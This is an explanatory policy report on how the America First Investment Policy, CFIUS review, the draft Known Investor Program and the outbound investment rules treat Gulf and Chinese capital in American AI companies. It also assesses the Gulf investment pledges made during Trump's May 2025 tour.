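# The America First Investment Policy and its treatment of Gulf and Chinese capital in American AI

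## The February 2025 memorandum and its limits on Chinese capital

Donald Trump signed the America First Investment Policy, a national security presidential memorandum, on 21 February 2025. He directed federal agencies to make investing in the United States easier for allies and partners and harder for investors tied to China, and to tighten the limits on American investment in Chinese technology. In the first policy clause, he justified staying open to foreign investment on the grounds that AI and other new technologies should be developed in America.

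The policy is awkward to apply to the Gulf states because their sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) have bought into American AI companies, and some of these funds also do business with China. How the policy affects them depends on the standard it sets and on what American officials can do about an investor who falls short of it.

### How CFIUS works

Most of the promises about incoming money depend on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists the other full members as the heads of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office.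 The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but supplies a threat analysis for each review. In 2007, prompted by a United Arab Emirates (UAE) firm's attempt to buy the commercial operations of six American ports, Congress passed the law that gave CFIUS formal statutory authority.

A covered transaction is a foreign investment that CFIUS has legal power to review. The clearest example is a purchase that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Under *§ 800.208 Control* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a dominant minority stake, a special share or a contract can be enough to give control, even if the investor never uses it.

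Since a 2018 reform, CFIUS can also review some smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A large AI developer could qualify through its technology or through its users' data. The size of the stake does not matter here. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* has the text of the rule, which applies if the investor gets any of these:

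- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, data or infrastructure, other than by voting shares

Filing is usually voluntary, but the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires it in two cases. First, a state-owned investor must file when it acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines this as buying at least 25 percent of the votes in the business when a single foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. Second, any foreign investor must file if it gains control or one of the rights above in a company whose critical technology would need an American export licence to reach that investor. Both filings are due 30 days before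 the deal closes.

A fund wholly owned by a Gulf government must file with CFIUS if it buys 30 percent of the votes in a sensitive AI company. If it buys 5 percent and a board observer seat, CFIUS can review the deal, but the fund need not report it unless the export-licence rule applies. If it buys 5 percent with none of the listed rights and no other means of control, CFIUS cannot review the deal.

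Only Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have exempt status. The US Treasury's *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States* lists no Gulf state, and the Congressional Research Service named the same four countries in August 2026. Qualifying investors from these countries can take minority stakes without review and are exempt from mandatory filing, though CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives them control. In *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under the regulations?*, the Treasury said it chose these countries because of their close intelligence sharing and defence ties with the United States.

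The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. If CFIUS needs more time after the review, it can investigate for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS investigates deals that put a foreign government in control unless it determines that they will not harm national security.

At the end of its review, CFIUS can clear the deal, clear it subject to a mitigation agreement (conditions that the investors accept), or refer it to the President, who alone can prohibit it and has 15 days to decide. Clearance brings a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not normally reopen the case. A deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely, so many investors file even when they don't have to.

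CFIUS reported that in 2025 it cleared 67 percent of covered transactions, counting declarations and notices together, within the first 30 or 45 days, excluding days when a lapse in government funding had stopped the clock. But 114 of the 207 notices went on to investigation, and the law firm Kirkland (2026) found that since 2022 almost a quarter of notices had run past 90 days and ended with the parties withdrawing and refiling. A fast track could therefore save a frequent investor a meaningful amount of time.

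The law requires CFIUS to keep its cases confidential, including whether a filing exists. The public sees presidential orders and annual totals, but little about how the committee treated any one investor.

### What section 2 promises

Section 2 of the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025) sets out the policy in twelve clauses. Clause (a) welcomes money from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". The text names no ally, in the Gulf or elsewhere, and the description fits Norway and Singapore as well as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Section 1 warns that China pursues American technology "often through partner companies or investment funds in third countries". A Gulf fund with Chinese partners could fit either description.

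Under clause (b), the policy's central provision, a foreign investor in sensitive sectors is to face lighter restrictions the more "verifiable distance and independence" it has from the practices China and other adversaries use to buy companies and acquire technology, which Trump calls "predatory". The investor has to be able to prove this distance. But because the distance is measured from China's predatory practices rather than from China itself, a fund could argue that it qualifies for lighter restrictions even if it owns shares in Chinese companies or runs an office in Beijing.

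That argument is harder to make under clause (c), which provides for a "fast-track" process, based on objective standards, for investors from specified allied and partner sources. In return, they must "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries". The clause has no scale and does not mention predatory practices, but it does not define partnering either. A joint venture with a Chinese state company surely counts, though a small holding in a listed Chinese firm may not. The Treasury has since proposed a Known Investor Program to carry out this clause, and that proposal contains the details of the test.

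Section 4 lists the adversary countries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Clause (d) promises faster environmental reviews for any investment above $1 billion.

Clauses (e) and (f) set out the measures against Chinese investors. The administration would stop people affiliated with China from buying critical American businesses, "allowing only those investments that serve American interests", and would use CFIUS to keep them out of technology, critical infrastructure, healthcare, farming, energy and raw materials. It would seek wider powers for CFIUS over "greenfield" projects, where a foreign company builds a new operation instead of buying an existing one. Under clause (f), the administration would also limit adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence".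 Limits on acquisitions alone would not prevent such access, because a Chinese company could open a new laboratory in California and hire American researchers without acquiring anything.

In clause (g), Trump promised to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. He wanted mitigation agreements in general to consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. This could hurt Chinese investors, since officials who cannot impose lasting conditions may prefer to refuse a deal. The staff time saved would go to investors from key partner countries.

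In clause (h), Trump promises that the United States will continue to welcome passive investment from "all foreign persons". Passive investment here means a non-controlling stake with no vote, board seat or other governance right, no managerial influence and no access to non-public technology or technical information. "All foreign persons" includes Chinese investors, even though he promises in clause (f) to restrict them in the same sectors.

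This definition covers roughly the minority stakes that the CFIUS rule leaves out, so the investments welcomed in clause (h) are mostly ones that CFIUS could not have reviewed anyway. The definition is slightly narrower because it excludes shares with votes, whereas voting one's shares does not by itself trigger the CFIUS rule. A Gulf fund therefore does not have to prove its distance from China to take a truly passive stake. The standard in clause (b) starts to matter when the fund wants a board seat, technical information or control.

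The last four clauses, (i) to (l), mainly concern American investment in China. They cover sanctions, a review of the existing limits on outbound investment, a possible end to the 1984 tax treaty with China, and closer scrutiny of Chinese companies listed on American exchanges.

The memorandum did not change any rules on the day Trump signed it. It instructs cabinet members to act "to the extent permitted by law". The Treasury still has to write regulations where the policy needs them, and only Congress can give CFIUS powers it lacks. The final section also rules out any enforceable right or benefit, so a fund that believes it has shown its distance from China cannot sue for easier treatment. CFIUS can still treat some investors more leniently without new rules, because it already judges case by case how much of a threat each one poses. Its cases are confidential, so outsiders have no good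 way to check whether it has done so.

### Chinese money coming in

Trump has issued two orders against Chinese acquisitions since signing the memorandum. In July 2025 he required the Suirui Group to give up its interest in Jupiter Systems, which makes audiovisual equipment. In 2026 he blocked HieFo's acquisition of the semiconductor company EMCORE. The Congressional Research Service counts eleven such prohibitions since 1990, so two in about a year is a fast pace. But Trump used powers that presidents already had, and neither target was an AI developer.

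Trump also eased a restriction on an ally, letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after Joe Biden had blocked the purchase. The agreement that allowed the deal gives the American government some rights in U.S. Steel.

Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, shows that Chinese investors submitted 33 notices in 2025, up from 26 the year before and more than any other country (the UAE had 18). When Pillsbury counted distinct deals instead of filings, Japan, the UAE and Canada each had more than China, which suggests that Chinese buyers were withdrawing and refiling the same deals more often. That would fit tougher treatment, though it doesn't prove it, so the rise in notices doesn't necessarily mean that the policy failed to deter Chinese investors. Across all nationalities, parties abandoned seven deals that year after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or they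 refused its conditions. Most deals that fail at CFIUS end this way, without a presidential order.

The larger promises in clause (f) are unfulfilled. As of late August 2026, the Congressional Research Service could point only to bills introduced in Congress, including proposals to cover more farmland and to ban some investments from adversary countries. The one new investment law it listed covers American investment in China. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* likewise describes wider greenfield powers as something the memorandum directs officials to consider. The gap was already apparent in 2022, when CFIUS found that it had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. The Treasury has since brought more bases under the real estate rules, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the Department of Agriculture to share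 information about farmland. The Congressional Research Service reported no new CFIUS power over adversaries' access to AI talent.

The record on mitigation agreements is thin. CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices in 2025 and was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of the year. These totals do not show how many have an end date, which was the subject of clause (g). Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that reviews improved in the administration's first year but then slowed again in some cases, especially those involving mitigation. It attributes the slowdown partly to the backlog from a government shutdown that ran from February to the end of April 2026.

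### American money going out

The other half of the policy covers American investment in Chinese technology companies. A Treasury programme separate from CFIUS, the outbound investment rules, bans some of these investments and requires notice of others. Biden ordered the programme in 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025, seven weeks before the memorandum. The rules apply to American persons and companies, and hold them responsible for the foreign entities they control.

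The current rules for AI depend on a system's purpose and how much computing went into training it. According to National Law Review, an American investor must notify the Treasury if the Chinese company's system took more than 10^23 operations to train, and may not invest if it took more than 10^25, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. The programme has received fairly few notifications, about 100 in its first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

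The Treasury has also issued one penalty under its Outbound Investment Security Program. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment would have been legal if Amidi had notified the Treasury, but it did not. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and fined the company $200,000. The fine dates from July 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), but the Treasury did not announce it until 7 October. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the penalty advanced the America First Investment Policy.

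Congress has gone further on outbound investment than on inbound. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, wrote the outbound programme into statute and added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the original sectors of chips, quantum technology and AI. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the new target countries alongside China. The memorandum's list of adversaries contains the same five countries plus Venezuela.

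On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed the rule that would carry out the act. Its biggest change for AI is that it drops the thresholds. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer invest in a covered Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for AI in general, whether or not it is smarter than a human. Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud, in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), attribute the change to the speed of the technology, since no single benchmark can identify the advanced models for long. They read the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. An investment like Amidi's would then be prohibited,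 even if the investor filed a form.

The proposal would also apply to Chinese companies that have moved abroad. In 2025 the Treasury had trouble justifying its review of an American venture firm's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its legal domicile to Singapore. The proposal would cover a company if its main business activities are in China, or if a Chinese person can direct its management by contract or otherwise. Deals that now require only notice would become illegal if the target or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

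The proposed rule omits some restrictions that the memorandum raised. Clause (j) named aerospace, advanced manufacturing and directed energy as candidates for restriction, but the proposal does not add them as sectors. Trump also wanted officials to consider limits on publicly traded securities, but the rule would exclude stock purchases, along with other financial investments, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The same report says the rule would apply only above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) reads the rule more strictly, with small deals exempt from the duty to notify but not from the bans. Under a flat ban on AI, that would mean no AI investment is too small to be illegal.

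The old rules apply for now. Comments on the proposal close on 7 December 2026, the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and Wiley notes that the new rule would not be retroactive. Goujon and Bouchaud take the proposal as a sign that competition over technology will put hard limits on Trump's deal-making with Beijing. That conclusion may be premature. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) explains that the act leaves the technical parameters to the Treasury Secretary, who could therefore still narrow the AI ban while Washington and Beijing negotiate under a truce that runs into January.

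Even the broad version would leave Gulf funds largely unrestricted. A sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh is not an American person, and no American controls it, so it could invest in a Chinese AI developer that American investors are barred from backing. The proposal would affect some of the funds' employees, because an American executive at a foreign company would have to personally notify the Treasury of any notifiable deal he or she knowingly directs. Any consequences for the fund itself would come from CFIUS, the next time the fund sought more than a passive stake in an American company.

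## The Known Investor Program and its test of distance from China

The Treasury is carrying out the memorandum's fast-track clause through the Known Investor Program, which would collect information on frequent foreign investors before they file a deal with CFIUS. The program is not yet in force, but the Treasury published draft eligibility criteria in February 2026. They are the most detailed account so far of how officials might measure an investor's distance from China. Under the draft, a fund with large stakes in Chinese companies can still be eligible, but one piece of Huawei equipment in its office could disqualify it.

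### From the announcement to the pilot

On 8 May 2025 the Treasury announced that it would create a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries. Goren, O'Brien and Shin (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the plan as a "Known Investors" portal where investors would supply information before a filing. It would start as a pilot and then evolve.

Officials had the Gulf in mind from the start. A Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) the next day cited unnamed people who said the administration had discussed including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which Trump was about to visit, and some European and Asian countries in the program. Treasury officials had also suggested a "knowledge base" on the main Gulf investment entities, so that those funds could file less new information with each deal. Under Biden, CFIUS had scrutinised the same funds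 over their perceived closeness to China.

Gulf funds wanted a program like this. *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026) reports that they complained that CFIUS took too long and that its decisions were hard to understand. In 2023, Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm had to give up its stake in an AI chip start-up backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who runs Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, said in 2025 that the fund could invest much more in the United States without such restrictions.

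For the pilot, CFIUS asked a sample of its most frequent filers from different countries to complete a questionnaire longer than its normal filing form. The participants' names are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether any Gulf fund took part.

The Treasury then published a request for comment on 9 February 2026, with 45 questions and a deadline of 18 March. *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*, a note from around that time by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, anticipated a final notice later in 2026. But Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that Christopher Pilkerton, the assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, said in September that he expected the program to launch in early 2027. The program was then still in its pilot stage, and the Treasury could change the criteria.

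### Who could join

The announcement was about allied and partner countries, but the draft does not list them. Its criteria concern the investor's own record with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries and sanctioned parties. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out that the criteria are not formally limited to particular countries. A Gulf fund could therefore apply without Washington first deciding whether the fund's home state counts as an ally.

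The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists fifteen criteria. Investors would assess themselves against the criteria and certify their answers, and one wrong answer would exclude an entity.

First, the investor must be foreign, must have submitted at least three distinct covered transactions or real estate deals to CFIUS in the past three years, and must expect to submit another within twelve months. A deal that the parties withdrew and refiled counts once. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring one approval among the three, but under the Treasury's wording, a case would also qualify if CFIUS answered a short declaration by saying that it could not reach a conclusion. CFIUS must also not have notified the investor in the past five years of a material misstatement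 or a material breach of a mitigation agreement.

The remaining criteria concern adversary countries and American restricted lists. An entity would be ineligible if:

- it or its parent has its headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country
- it or its parent is on one of six restricted lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List (foreign parties subject to special export restrictions) and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies
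- an adversary government, or anyone on those lists, owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director
- another company based in an adversary country, or a national of one, owns more than 25 percent of it
- any of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or is mainly located in one
- more than half of its employees, all of its factories or all of its research facilities are in adversary countries
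- it knowingly uses equipment, components or infrastructure from companies on the Entity List, the Military End User List or the Pentagon's list, or builds them into products or services for others

These tests vary a lot in strictness. A single Chinese director is enough for an investor to fail, but a manufacturer with nineteen of its twenty factories in China would pass the factory test. The 25 percent limit applies to each owner separately so, read literally, it would allow three private Chinese companies to own a quarter of an investor each, or 75 percent in total.

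The outcome of the test also depends on which entities the investor lists. The Consumer Technology Association, an American trade group, feared that a multinational might have to report on hundreds of subsidiaries and asked the Treasury to narrow the definition (CTA 2026). But the Treasury's text already says that the list "could include only the Foreign Investor itself". If so, a fund could leave out a subsidiary that would fail the test, and only the subsidiary would lose access to the program.

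### The questionnaire

Eligible investors would answer questions in five groups: legal structure, personnel, business, dealings with the American government, and distance from adversary countries. They would have to identify every owner with more than 5 percent, provide personal details of directors and officers, and describe their limited partners (the outside investors in their funds) and frequent co-investors. The Treasury would also ask how an investor's board representatives pass on information about the companies they oversee, and the answer could be one of the more useful ones when an AI company has a foreign director.

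On distance from adversary countries, the questionnaire would cover:

- investment partners located in an adversary country, wherever the investor has at least a 10 percent interest in the investment
- funds and entities based in an adversary country, and the investor's portfolio there
- how it chooses targets and its strategy for each sector there, with planned investments for the next 24 months and a pipeline for the next five years
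- ties to adversary governments, including subsidies received and services provided
- business lines located in adversary countries, and certain hardware or software bought from them

The Treasury expects investors "to demonstrate verifiable distance," but its draft sets no thresholds, such as how much Chinese business would be too much. The draft also does not specify whether CFIUS could refuse known-investor status because of an investor's answers or would only keep them on file for the next deal. The answers would be confidential, like other CFIUS filings.

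### A hypothetical Gulf fund

A hypothetical fund, wholly owned by a Gulf government, has submitted four distinct deals to CFIUS in three years. CFIUS cleared two of them, and the fund plans to submit another within a year. It owns 30 percent of a Chinese AI developer, bought alongside a Chinese state investor, and 6 percent of a manufacturer on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Fifteen of its 1,500 employees work in Beijing under a senior vice president. Some of the network equipment at its head office comes from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

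| Fact about the hypothetical fund | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Four deals submitted, two cleared, another planned | Meets the filing criteria |
| Full ownership by a Gulf government | Must disclose, no bar |
| 30 percent of a Chinese AI developer | Must disclose, no bar |
| Chinese state co-investor in that developer | Must disclose, no bar |
| 6 percent of a listed Chinese military company | Must disclose, no bar |
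| Fifteen employees in Beijing | Must disclose, no bar |
| Senior vice president based in Beijing | Disqualified |
| Huawei equipment at head office | Disqualified |

The fund fails, but it could fix both problems by moving the executive to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh and replacing the equipment. It would not have to sell any Chinese shares. Its stake in the military company does not disqualify it, because the restricted lists apply to the investor, its parent and its larger owners, not to the companies it invests in.

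The Chinese state investor would matter more if it owned part of the fund itself. If the two instead set up a joint vehicle and split it equally, the vehicle would be ineligible because an adversary government would hold more than 10 percent of it. The fund could still apply on its own and leave the vehicle off its list of entities, but it would have to describe the relationship in the questionnaire.

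The equipment rule may be the hardest to apply. It sets no minimum quantity, so in principle one router could disqualify an investor, although an investor only has to answer to the best of its knowledge. The rule also covers "infrastructure", and it is unclear whether a fund counts as using Huawei infrastructure if its mobile phone provider uses it. If so, the rule could exclude almost any investor in a country where Huawei supplied the network.

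### Investing in China and partnering with it

None of the Treasury's draft criteria enforces the memorandum's condition that investors avoid partnering with adversaries, though the Treasury presents them as the objective standards the memorandum called for. A fund can invest jointly with a Chinese state company and still be eligible for the fast track, because the draft only requires investors to disclose such partnerships.

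There is some logic to this, because owners, directors and equipment can let Beijing direct an investor or spy on it. A stake in a Chinese company usually gives Beijing less leverage, and many investors from allied countries have one, so a ban on Chinese investments could leave the program with few members. CTA makes a similar argument, warning that the draft's broad questions about China "could effectively disqualify" companies with any commercial presence there. That overstates the danger at the eligibility stage, where a presence in China mostly doesn't count against a company. The rules on directors and equipment are more likely to hurt ordinary companies, such as a German manufacturer with one Chinese board member.

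Besides influence from Beijing, Gulf funds also raise concerns about technology leakage. Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official now at the Center for a New American Security, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the administration would have to weigh the risk of "indirect technology leakage to China". A fund that owns a third of a Chinese AI developer would profit if American know-how reached that company, even if no Chinese citizen worked for the fund. The criteria do not cover that motive. CFIUS could identify it from the questionnaire, but would then be judging it confidentially and without a published standard, much as it does now.

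Investing in China does not make an investor ineligible, and the draft does not define "partnering." The text would allow a lenient official to fast-track the hypothetical fund after it replaced its routers, or a strict one to treat its Chinese stakes as a reason for a long review.

### Passive investors and the filing requirement

An investor becomes eligible by submitting covered transactions, which do not include purely passive stakes. A fund that has passively invested billions in American AI companies could therefore have no filings that count toward eligibility.

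This matters little to the fund as long as it stays passive, because there is no review to speed up. It matters more to the government, which would learn nothing through the program about the Chinese ties of an investor that may be among the largest shareholders in an AI company. If the fund later wanted a board seat, it would have to start with an ordinary filing. HSF Kramer notes that investors who file only occasionally may not fit the criteria, and may not want to share so much internal information with no deal pending.

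A fund with other American business can get around this, because the filings can be for any covered transaction, or even for real estate. A sovereign wealth fund with a broad portfolio could qualify through three deals in ports, hospitals or land near a military base, then use its status for an AI deal. The UAE's 18 notices in 2025 came from all Emirati investors together, so they do not prove that any single fund has the necessary three, but the biggest ones probably do.

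### How much time it could save

The Treasury has avoided promising much. Participation "would not guarantee a particular outcome", and CFIUS confirms that neither its jurisdiction nor the statutory process would change. The benefits are also undecided, and the Treasury asked the public which ones it should offer in its request for comment.

The program has limited room to speed up reviews. Over the past five years, CFIUS approved about 70 percent of covered transactions in the first stage of review and more than 90 percent overall. For most deals, the program could at best shorten a review that already ends at the first stage. HSF Kramer adds that frequent filers have especially little to gain, because CFIUS has already studied them. CFIUS would also still have to assess how sensitive the American company is and look into any co-investors who are not in the program.

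These averages may understate the benefit to Gulf funds. State-owned buyers are more likely to face a full investigation, and the funds complain of waiting for months. If prior knowledge of a fund's structure let CFIUS finish in 45 days instead of 90, the time saved would help the fund in a competitive sale.

Other lawyers are about as unsure. Clifford Chance (2026) asks whether many investors will find participation worthwhile. *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) says the program could be "quite valuable" for well-documented frequent filers who operate mainly in low-risk countries, but warns that the disclosures go beyond those in a typical review. Gulf funds with large Chinese portfolios don't fit that investor profile well. They would also be giving the US government their five-year plans for China in return for an unspecified benefit. In September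 2026, HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) still called the practical benefits uncertain.

CTA wants the Treasury to say whether program members would get faster initial reviews, less paperwork or a presumption of lower risk. The Treasury has not proposed such a presumption, which would matter most for national security because a fund's past answers would count in its favour in a new deal.

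No Gulf fund appears to have filed a public comment. Cleary Gottlieb, which advises foreign investors, filed one saying it wants a "workable, broadly available program", but did not name any clients. The funds have pressed their case in meetings and interviews.

### Investors who hide their ownership

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, supports the program's aims but considers it poorly suited to the main problem. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, Swift and Soh (2026) argue on the foundation's behalf that the biggest challenge for CFIUS is opaque ownership, not slow approvals. A voluntary program collects information only from investors who are willing to disclose it, so it does not affect a Chinese buyer who sets up an American shell company and never files.

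One of their examples is Wright USA, which insured CIA and FBI officials. China's Fosun Group bought it through a chain of companies in 2015, and CFIUS looked into the deal only afterwards. Another is Canyon Bridge, a Delaware-registered investment firm that offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor in 2016 with money from the Chinese state. This is less convincing evidence of a blind spot, because Canyon Bridge did eventually file with CFIUS and Trump blocked the purchase in 2017.

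Swift and Soh are right that the program would not catch such buyers, but a faster process for known investors was never likely to. Most of their remedy lies outside the program. They want full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to disclose their real owners, and CFIUS powers over some greenfield projects. Their objection also applies less to Gulf state funds, whose owners are known. With these funds, the difficulty is deciding how much Chinese business is acceptable once CFIUS knows about it.

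Two other proposals would affect the Gulf more. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, proposes in its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) that Congress create a "white list" of approved nations, ideally ones that join American-led trade and technology partnerships. Swift and Soh would instead disqualify investors from more countries, including some that help adversaries evade sanctions or obtain controlled technology. They mention intermediaries in Turkey and Singapore, but no Gulf state. Under either proposal, a Gulf fund's access would depend partly on its government's conduct, so replacing the Huawei equipment in its own offices would no longer be enough.

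## Gulf pledges of May 2025 and Gulf stakes in American AI companies

Five days after the Treasury announced its fast track for allied investors, Trump began a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Between 13 and 16 May 2025 he announced deals that the White House valued at more than $2 trillion. Most of the deals with a published price were sales to the Gulf or projects there, and only a small part was Gulf investment in the United States. Gulf funds have since bought into the leading American AI companies, but news reports usually give the size of the whole funding round rather than the Gulf share.

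### What the White House announced

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia reports a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. In Qatar, Trump signed an agreement to generate an "economic exchange" of at least $1.2 trillion, and the *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Qatar also lists $243.5 billion in specific deals. The *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the UAE lists more than $200 billion in commercial deals. These were in addition to the UAE's promise in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

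The totals combine investment in the United States, purchases of American goods, and projects in the Gulf. The largest Saudi item is $142 billion of American arms. The largest Qatari items are $97 billion of projects for the American engineering firm Parsons and a $96 billion order for Boeing aircraft. The table sorts the priced deals in the three fact sheets, in billions of dollars.

| Country | Mainly investment in the United States | Purchases from American companies | Projects in the Gulf, or split between both countries |
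|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 40 | 163 | 80 |
| Qatar | 0 | 99 | 145 |
| UAE | 4 | 15 | 60 |

Some of the sorting is a judgement call. It assumes that Parsons' projects are in Qatar, and it puts $38 billion of possible Qatari defence spending, partly for an American air base there, in the last column. It leaves out a forecast that an Amazon cloud project will add $181 billion to the UAE's digital economy by 2033, because that isn't the price of a deal. On this count, investment in the United States is about 7 percent of the roughly $605 billion total.

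The White House called these deals "just a few of the many", so there may be American investment it did not list. But most of the $2 trillion has no published breakdown. Even the Saudi list adds up to only $282 billion of the $600 billion (Fortune, 2025).

### The AI items

The clearest AI investment in the United States was a plan by DataVolt, a Saudi company, to spend $20 billion on AI data centres and energy infrastructure there. DataVolt is also listed with Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber in an $80 billion plan for technology "in both countries", which does not specify how much each country would get.

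The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. The promise has no dollar figure or deadline, and its size depends on how much the UAE builds at home. The UAE and the United States plan a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 500 megawatts due by the end of 2026.

*The multi-trillion dollar deals agreed on Trump's trip* (Pasquali, 2025) lists several projects for Humain, a new Saudi AI company. Humain would get several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, had a $10 billion agreement with AMD, and planned to invest more than $5 billion with Amazon in an "AI Zone" in the kingdom. The Amazon project also appears in the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of company statements about deals "secured for America".

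### Why outside estimates were lower

At the end of the trip, Magid, Saini and Mills of Reuters calculated that the deals totaled about $730 billion. Corporate agreements accounted for up to $549 billion of this, and arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Qatar for the rest.

Even $730 billion is probably too high, because many of the corporate agreements were non-binding. The oil company Saudi Aramco announced 34 deals worth up to $90 billion, most of them memorandums of understanding with no stated value. One of the 34, a 20-year purchase of liquefied natural gas, was already months old. Elizabeth Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, similarly wrote in *Unpacking Trump's 2025 Gulf Investment Tour* (2025) that many of the deals had probably been in progress under Biden.

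Qatar accounts for much of the gap between the two totals, since the White House counted the full $1.2 trillion exchange. Oxford Economics noted that a plan by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years would narrow the gap. More than $450 billion would still be unexplained, and a Qatari official told Reuters that the $500 billion did not yet include anything concrete.

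It is also doubtful that the Gulf states could afford their pledges. In Dawn, the economist Tim Callen calculated that Saudi Arabia's pledge of $600 billion over four years would take 12 percent of its GDP each year, which he called "unrealistically huge". The UAE's $140 billion a year would be more than a quarter of its national income.

Together these two pledges imply $290 billion a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports that investors from all foreign countries spent $232.2 billion in 2025 on buying, starting or expanding American businesses. The comparison is rough because the bureau's figure covers direct investment, which excludes small shareholdings and most lending that the Gulf states could count towards their pledges.

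Trump put the value of his first-term deals with Saudi Arabia at $450 billion, but all trade and investment between the two countries from 2017 to 2020 came to less than $300 billion, according to Arab Gulf States Institute data that Magid and colleagues cite. That figure includes ordinary trade, so the deals themselves must have brought in less. Trump also celebrated about $110 billion in Saudi arms sales, of which only $14.5 billion had begun by 2018. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, therefore sees the $142 billion package as more of a long-term ambition than a firm commitment, though it adds that Saudi Arabia has bought tens of billions of dollars of American arms since Trump's first term.

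### The pledges since 2025

In November 2025 Saudi Arabia raised its pledge to nearly $1 trillion, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*. The war with Iran then strained the Gulf economies. Telegrafi's *Trouble for Trump* cites a Gulf official as saying that several states were reviewing whether they could use force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from a contract after an extraordinary event. By November 2026 the Gulf's ties with Washington were far shakier, according to Al-Monitor's *Gulf's $3 trillion US investment drive faces post-midterm Trump reckoning*, both because of the war and because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress.

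In a June 2026 press release, carried in UAE Preferred's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), the UAE government said it was "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets, but it disclosed neither the targets nor a total. Semafor reported that the US-UAE Business Council had counted more than $100 billion in investment and trade deals announced in the year after Trump's visit. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, so either the first-year target was lower or the government counts more than the council does.

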